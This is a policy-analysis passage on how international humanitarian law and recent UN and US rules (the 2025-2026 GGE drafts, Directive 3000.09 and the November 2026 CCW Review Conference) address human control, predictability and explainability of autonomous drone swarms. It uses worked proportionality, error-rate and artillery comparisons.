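At the UN talks, governments spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement through a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft from that December, would ban the use of a lethal autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law requires. States should also ensure that the people responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, and the draft suggests doing this through limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements.

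The draft defines such a weapon as a combination of "one or more weapons" and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. A swarm could therefore count as a single system, and the commander would have to anticipate the swarm's effects on people and objects, but not each drone's actions.

According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a later draft, from July 2026, required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, and added requirements for traceability and explainability. If drones bid against one another for targets, the swarm as a whole selects them, so testing one drone at a time could not show that target selection is predictable.

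Governments disagreed in September about the wording on predictability and reliability. According to an automatic transcript of the debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Mexico welcomed the wording as a foundation for human control, and Ukraine called the requirement common sense. Australia and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately". Singapore mentioned that several delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, kept asking what standard of predictability the text required, but nobody in that exchange offered a number.

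The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, also weakened the requirement for understanding. The December text called for states to ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood". In a United Nations transcript of 3 September, he explains that the revised text requires only that they "can be understood", because understanding is difficult to ensure. A developer could perhaps satisfy the new wording with a clear manual, even if the commander had not understood it.

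The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. According to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the report requires control and human judgement to ensure that these weapons are used lawfully. It also requires that their use and anticipated effects in different circumstances can be understood. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

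On the final day, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair made a clarification that could matter a lot for swarms. The chair distinguished between a "specific group of targets" that the people planning or carrying out an attack have selected, such as a particular formation, and a class of targets within which the system chooses. "Army trucks in this box" is a class, so a swarm with that order falls under the definition, but a swarm sent against one column of trucks that the commander has identified seems to fall outside it.

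The same reasoning could exclude the three-drone trench attacks in Ukraine, if the operator sees the position before ordering the attack. The software would still choose which bomber releases its bombs, but a person would have chosen the target. The definition depends on who picks the target, so it could leave out a swarm whose individual drones are very hard to predict.

States dispute the legal weight of even the adopted wording. Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia said states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves.

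The ICRC considered the July draft a good basis for negotiations but wanted it to also ban autonomous weapons that target people. It also wanted to limit the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Because such objects stay military wherever they are, a commander would have to foresee fewer changes on the ground, though drones could still mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one.

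### US Directive 3000.09

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials have described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon and the situation.

The testing requirements are more definite. Testers have to show that a weapon functions as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it has to stop or get further input from the operator.

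For a swarm, the directive mostly requires that the weapon as a whole be technically predictable and that it operate within set limits. It covers the weapon's effects less fully. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, which include hitting people or objects the operators did not mean to target. "Minimise" allows some errors, and the directive does not set a maximum rate.

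The directive also requires that trained operators find the controls readily understandable and that the relevant staff have an appropriate understanding of any AI in the weapon. Neither provision requires anyone to explain why a particular drone chose one truck over another.

| Standard | Main object of prediction | Understanding required |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC position, 2021 | Effects | People can understand and explain the effects |
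| UN draft, December 2025 | Effects, including those of a whole swarm | Capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects are understood |
| UN draft, July 2026 | Effects, and the functions that choose and engage targets | Traceability and explainability as well |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Performance of the whole weapon, within limits of time and area | Operators understand the controls; relevant staff understand the AI appropriately |

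### The November 2026 Review Conference

The expert group's report went to the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva in November. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had called the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, although it did not reflect all the progress in the talks.

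The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to hold two more years of talks, but not to negotiate a binding treaty. According to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), around 100 countries supported legally binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and Russia's opposition weakened the outcome. According to an Associated Press report carried by NPR, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. They will work by consensus, so a single government can block a result, and they left open whether the accord will be legally binding.

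The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Four days later, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric addressed the UN Security Council, and the ICRC (2026) headlined her speech with the principle that people must keep control of how wars are fought, whatever weapons or technology they use. That principle covers hostilities as a whole and sets no test for a drone, a swarm or its effects. For now, a commander with a swarm has to work from existing IHL and national policy.

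### Control over the swarm or over each strike

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli argue in their 2020 study for UNIDIR that human control has to move from the individual drones to the swarm as a whole. Paul Scharre made a similar argument in *The Coming Swarm* (2014), written for the Center for a New American Security. He expected people to supervise the mission while the vehicles manoeuvred and carried out tasks on their own.

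In 2019 the weapons policy organisation Article 36, in a discussion paper on swarms, and the researcher Maaike Verbruggen, in *The Question of Swarms Control*, doubted that it would be enough for a commander to direct the swarm well as a whole. Each use of force still hits a particular object in a particular place, and somebody has to judge whether that strike is acceptable.

Supporters of swarm-level control can reasonably reply that commanders set an objective, an area and rules for opening fire, but have never chosen every target for every soldier. The law still accepts that they control the operation. Directing 100 drones one by one would probably make control worse, because the operator experiments showed that frequent commands can break a swarm apart.

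The sceptics can answer that a soldier is a person with legal duties who can notice a clinic beside the target and hold fire. Replacing 100 soldiers with 100 drones removes 100 people who could have made that judgement. Nobody below the commander is then checking the targets, even though the commander's role may look the same on an organisation chart.

This seems right to me as far as soldiers go, but it does not show that a person must control each drone.

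A swarm can find its own routes, divide the search among its drones and replace lost drones while a person approves each strike, as in the procedure Fink and Westlake describe.

Whether a person can approve every strike depends more on the pace of attacks than on the number of drones. If 100 drones make ten attacks spread evenly over 30 minutes, the operator has three minutes for each. If all 100 attack within one minute, perhaps to overwhelm air defences, the operator has 0.6 seconds for each and can't make a real judgement. Jamming can also prevent approval by cutting the operator's link to the drones. In that case, either the drones hold their fire or the commander must have foreseen their attacks well enough before launch.

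### Ten trucks out of forty

In the 100-drone example, suppose the search area contains 40 army trucks and the commander expects the swarm to destroy ten of them. Each truck is equally likely to be among the ten. One is parked beside a clinic, and bombing that truck would kill an average of eight civilians. The other 39 are in open fields.

The chance that the swarm attacks the truck beside the clinic is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%, so the mission has 0.25 × 8 = 2 expected civilian deaths. The commander weighs two expected deaths against ten trucks when judging the whole mission, but eight deaths against one truck when judging only the strike beside the clinic. A military lawyer might accept the mission and reject that strike, even though the mission may include it.

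Each side has some support in the law. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty with the main rules on attacks, prohibits attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. When the United Kingdom and several other countries joined the treaty, they declared that this advantage is the one expected from the attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. If the whole mission is one attack, the commander can count all ten trucks toward the military advantage.

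But the protocol also requires an attacker choosing between military targets that offer a similar advantage to pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. A one-in-four chance of bombing the truck by the clinic is hard to justify when 39 other trucks are available. The protocol also prohibits bombardment that treats clearly separate military targets in a town as a single target. A commander who looks only at the total comes close to planning that way, although a swarm that aims at each truck separately is not quite doing what the protocol prohibits.

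If the commander knows about the clinic before launch, a swarm-level limit can solve the problem. An exclusion zone around the clinic leaves the swarm 39 trucks to choose from, and the commander still doesn't need to know which ten it will attack. If the clinic opened that morning and isn't on any map, there will be no exclusion zone, and the forecast of ten trucks wouldn't alert the commander to it. A person looking at the drone's camera image just before the strike might notice the clinic, and so might software designed to recognise one.

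I therefore favour swarm-level control for movement, and for strikes where the commander knows what is on the ground and it is unlikely to change. In populated areas, the sceptics have the better argument.

### When an error rate counts as foreseeing harm

So far every target has been a real army truck. The drones can also attack the wrong object, on average 0.1 times per mission in the running example. A commander who knows this rate and has some information about what the wrong objects would be can foresee how much harm to expect, but not who will suffer it.

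A commander could hardly claim to be surprised by wrong attacks over a long campaign. A hundred missions produce ten of them on average, and if the drones err independently, the chance of completing all 100 without one is about one in 22,000. A commander who launches only one of those missions can truthfully say that it will probably go well, but the general who ordered the campaign knows that the drones will almost certainly attack some civilians by mistake.

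Knowing the rate does not settle whether the attacks are lawful. The rule against excessive harm covers civilians harmed as a side effect of an attack on a military target. When a drone mistakes a bus for an army truck, the bus is the target, so lawyers would ask whether the attacker did everything feasible to verify that the target was military. They generally do not treat an honest and reasonable mistake as a violation.

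A mistake is less clearly reasonable if the commander knew beforehand how often it would happen. Commanders also know that pilots sometimes misidentify targets when they send pilots out, but I think this comparison supports using the swarm only if its checks are as good as the attacker could feasibly make them. Suppose there is time for an operator to review each target, and the review would catch four out of five wrong ones, reducing wrong attacks from 0.1 per mission to 0.02. A commander who launches without that review has not done everything feasible.

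The error rate therefore helps show what precautions the commander should take, but it can't replace them. The UN draft's phrase "anticipated and limited" fits this reading, because a commander who can state the rate has anticipated the harm but not yet limited it.

### The comparison with artillery

Commanders have long fired artillery without knowing where each shell will land. They know the pattern instead. In a simplified model where shells scatter equally in all directions, with half of them landing within a distance c of the aim point, the fraction that lands further away than r is

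2^(−(r/c)²)

If c is 100 metres, one shell in 512 lands more than 300 metres away, and one in about 65,000 lands more than 400 metres away. With 100 shells, the chance that any of them lands beyond 400 metres is about 0.15%.

Artillery resembles a drone swarm in that gunners can predict the pattern of shells without predicting where any single shell will land. If that unpredictability were enough to make a weapon unlawful, most artillery would be unlawful, and it is not. Artillery also has common-cause failures, since a wrong wind measurement or a mistyped coordinate moves the whole pattern.

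The comparison fails mainly because a person chose the aim point, whereas the drones in a swarm choose their own. The commander can examine everything within 400 metres of the chosen point, an area of about half a square kilometre. A swarm that looks for trucks in a 5-by-5-kilometre box could strike anywhere in 25 square kilometres, about 50 times as much ground.

Drones also make a different kind of error from shells. If 200 civilian trucks were scattered across that box, a stray shell landing at a random spot in it would come within 20 metres of one only about 1% of the time. A drone that mistakes a civilian truck for an army truck steers towards it, so it is much more likely to hit one.

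An enemy can change what a drone's camera sees but can't easily change how a shell flies, so gunners can also continue to rely on firing tables. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, while a bus has half an hour to drive into the swarm's area.

If a person gave a swarm 100 fixed aim points and the swarm only assigned drones to them, it would be much more like artillery. The drones could swap targets throughout their approach without changing which places were at risk.

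Judges have had trouble setting a legal threshold for dispersion, even for artillery. In 2011 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, largely because shells had landed more than 200 metres from any target the judges considered legitimate. Appeals judges overturned the convictions in 2012 because the trial judges had not explained where the 200 metres came from. A court judging a swarm by its error rate would face the same difficulty, with much less experience of the weapon.

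### Whether an unexplained process can distinguish lawful targets

The September 2026 debate on explainability raised the question of whether software meets the law's requirement of distinction if it correctly separates army trucks from civilian ones in repeated tests but nobody can explain how. Error rates do not settle this question. One view is that such software does meet the requirement, because the law is concerned with what an attack is directed at. A soldier who recognises an enemy tank at a glance may also be unable to list the features that identified it.

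The United Kingdom took a middle position in the debate. It said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are technical terms with no distinct legal meaning, but it wanted a weapon's performance, behaviour and outputs to be explainable to the people who make decisions about its development and use. It took "traceable" to mean that the data and logic behind an AI system's outputs can be reconstructed, and it favoured dropping the term because explainability largely covers this already.

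An explanation is useful for legal reasons as well as for trust. Whether a truck is a lawful target depends partly on who is using it and for what, which a camera may not show. If engineers know which features the software responds to, lawyers can ask whether those features are related to military use.

Suppose every army truck in the training images stood in a row, and the software learned to look for rows. It could pass all its tests and then mistake trucks lined up at a food market for army trucks. Reviewers would reject the software before launch if they knew it looked for rows, but they could miss the problem if they had only the test scores, just as the valley swarm's coverage figures did not reveal its problem at dusk.

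An unexplained process can therefore distinguish lawful targets in the conditions where people have tested it, but its use in other conditions is hard to justify. An explanation matters most to the developers and legal reviewers who approve the weapon, because an operator with a few seconds to decide could do little with one. The operator needs to know what the software looks for and what nearby could be mistaken for it. For example, if the software looks for rows of trucks, the operator needs to know that it is market day and civilian trucks may be parked in rows.
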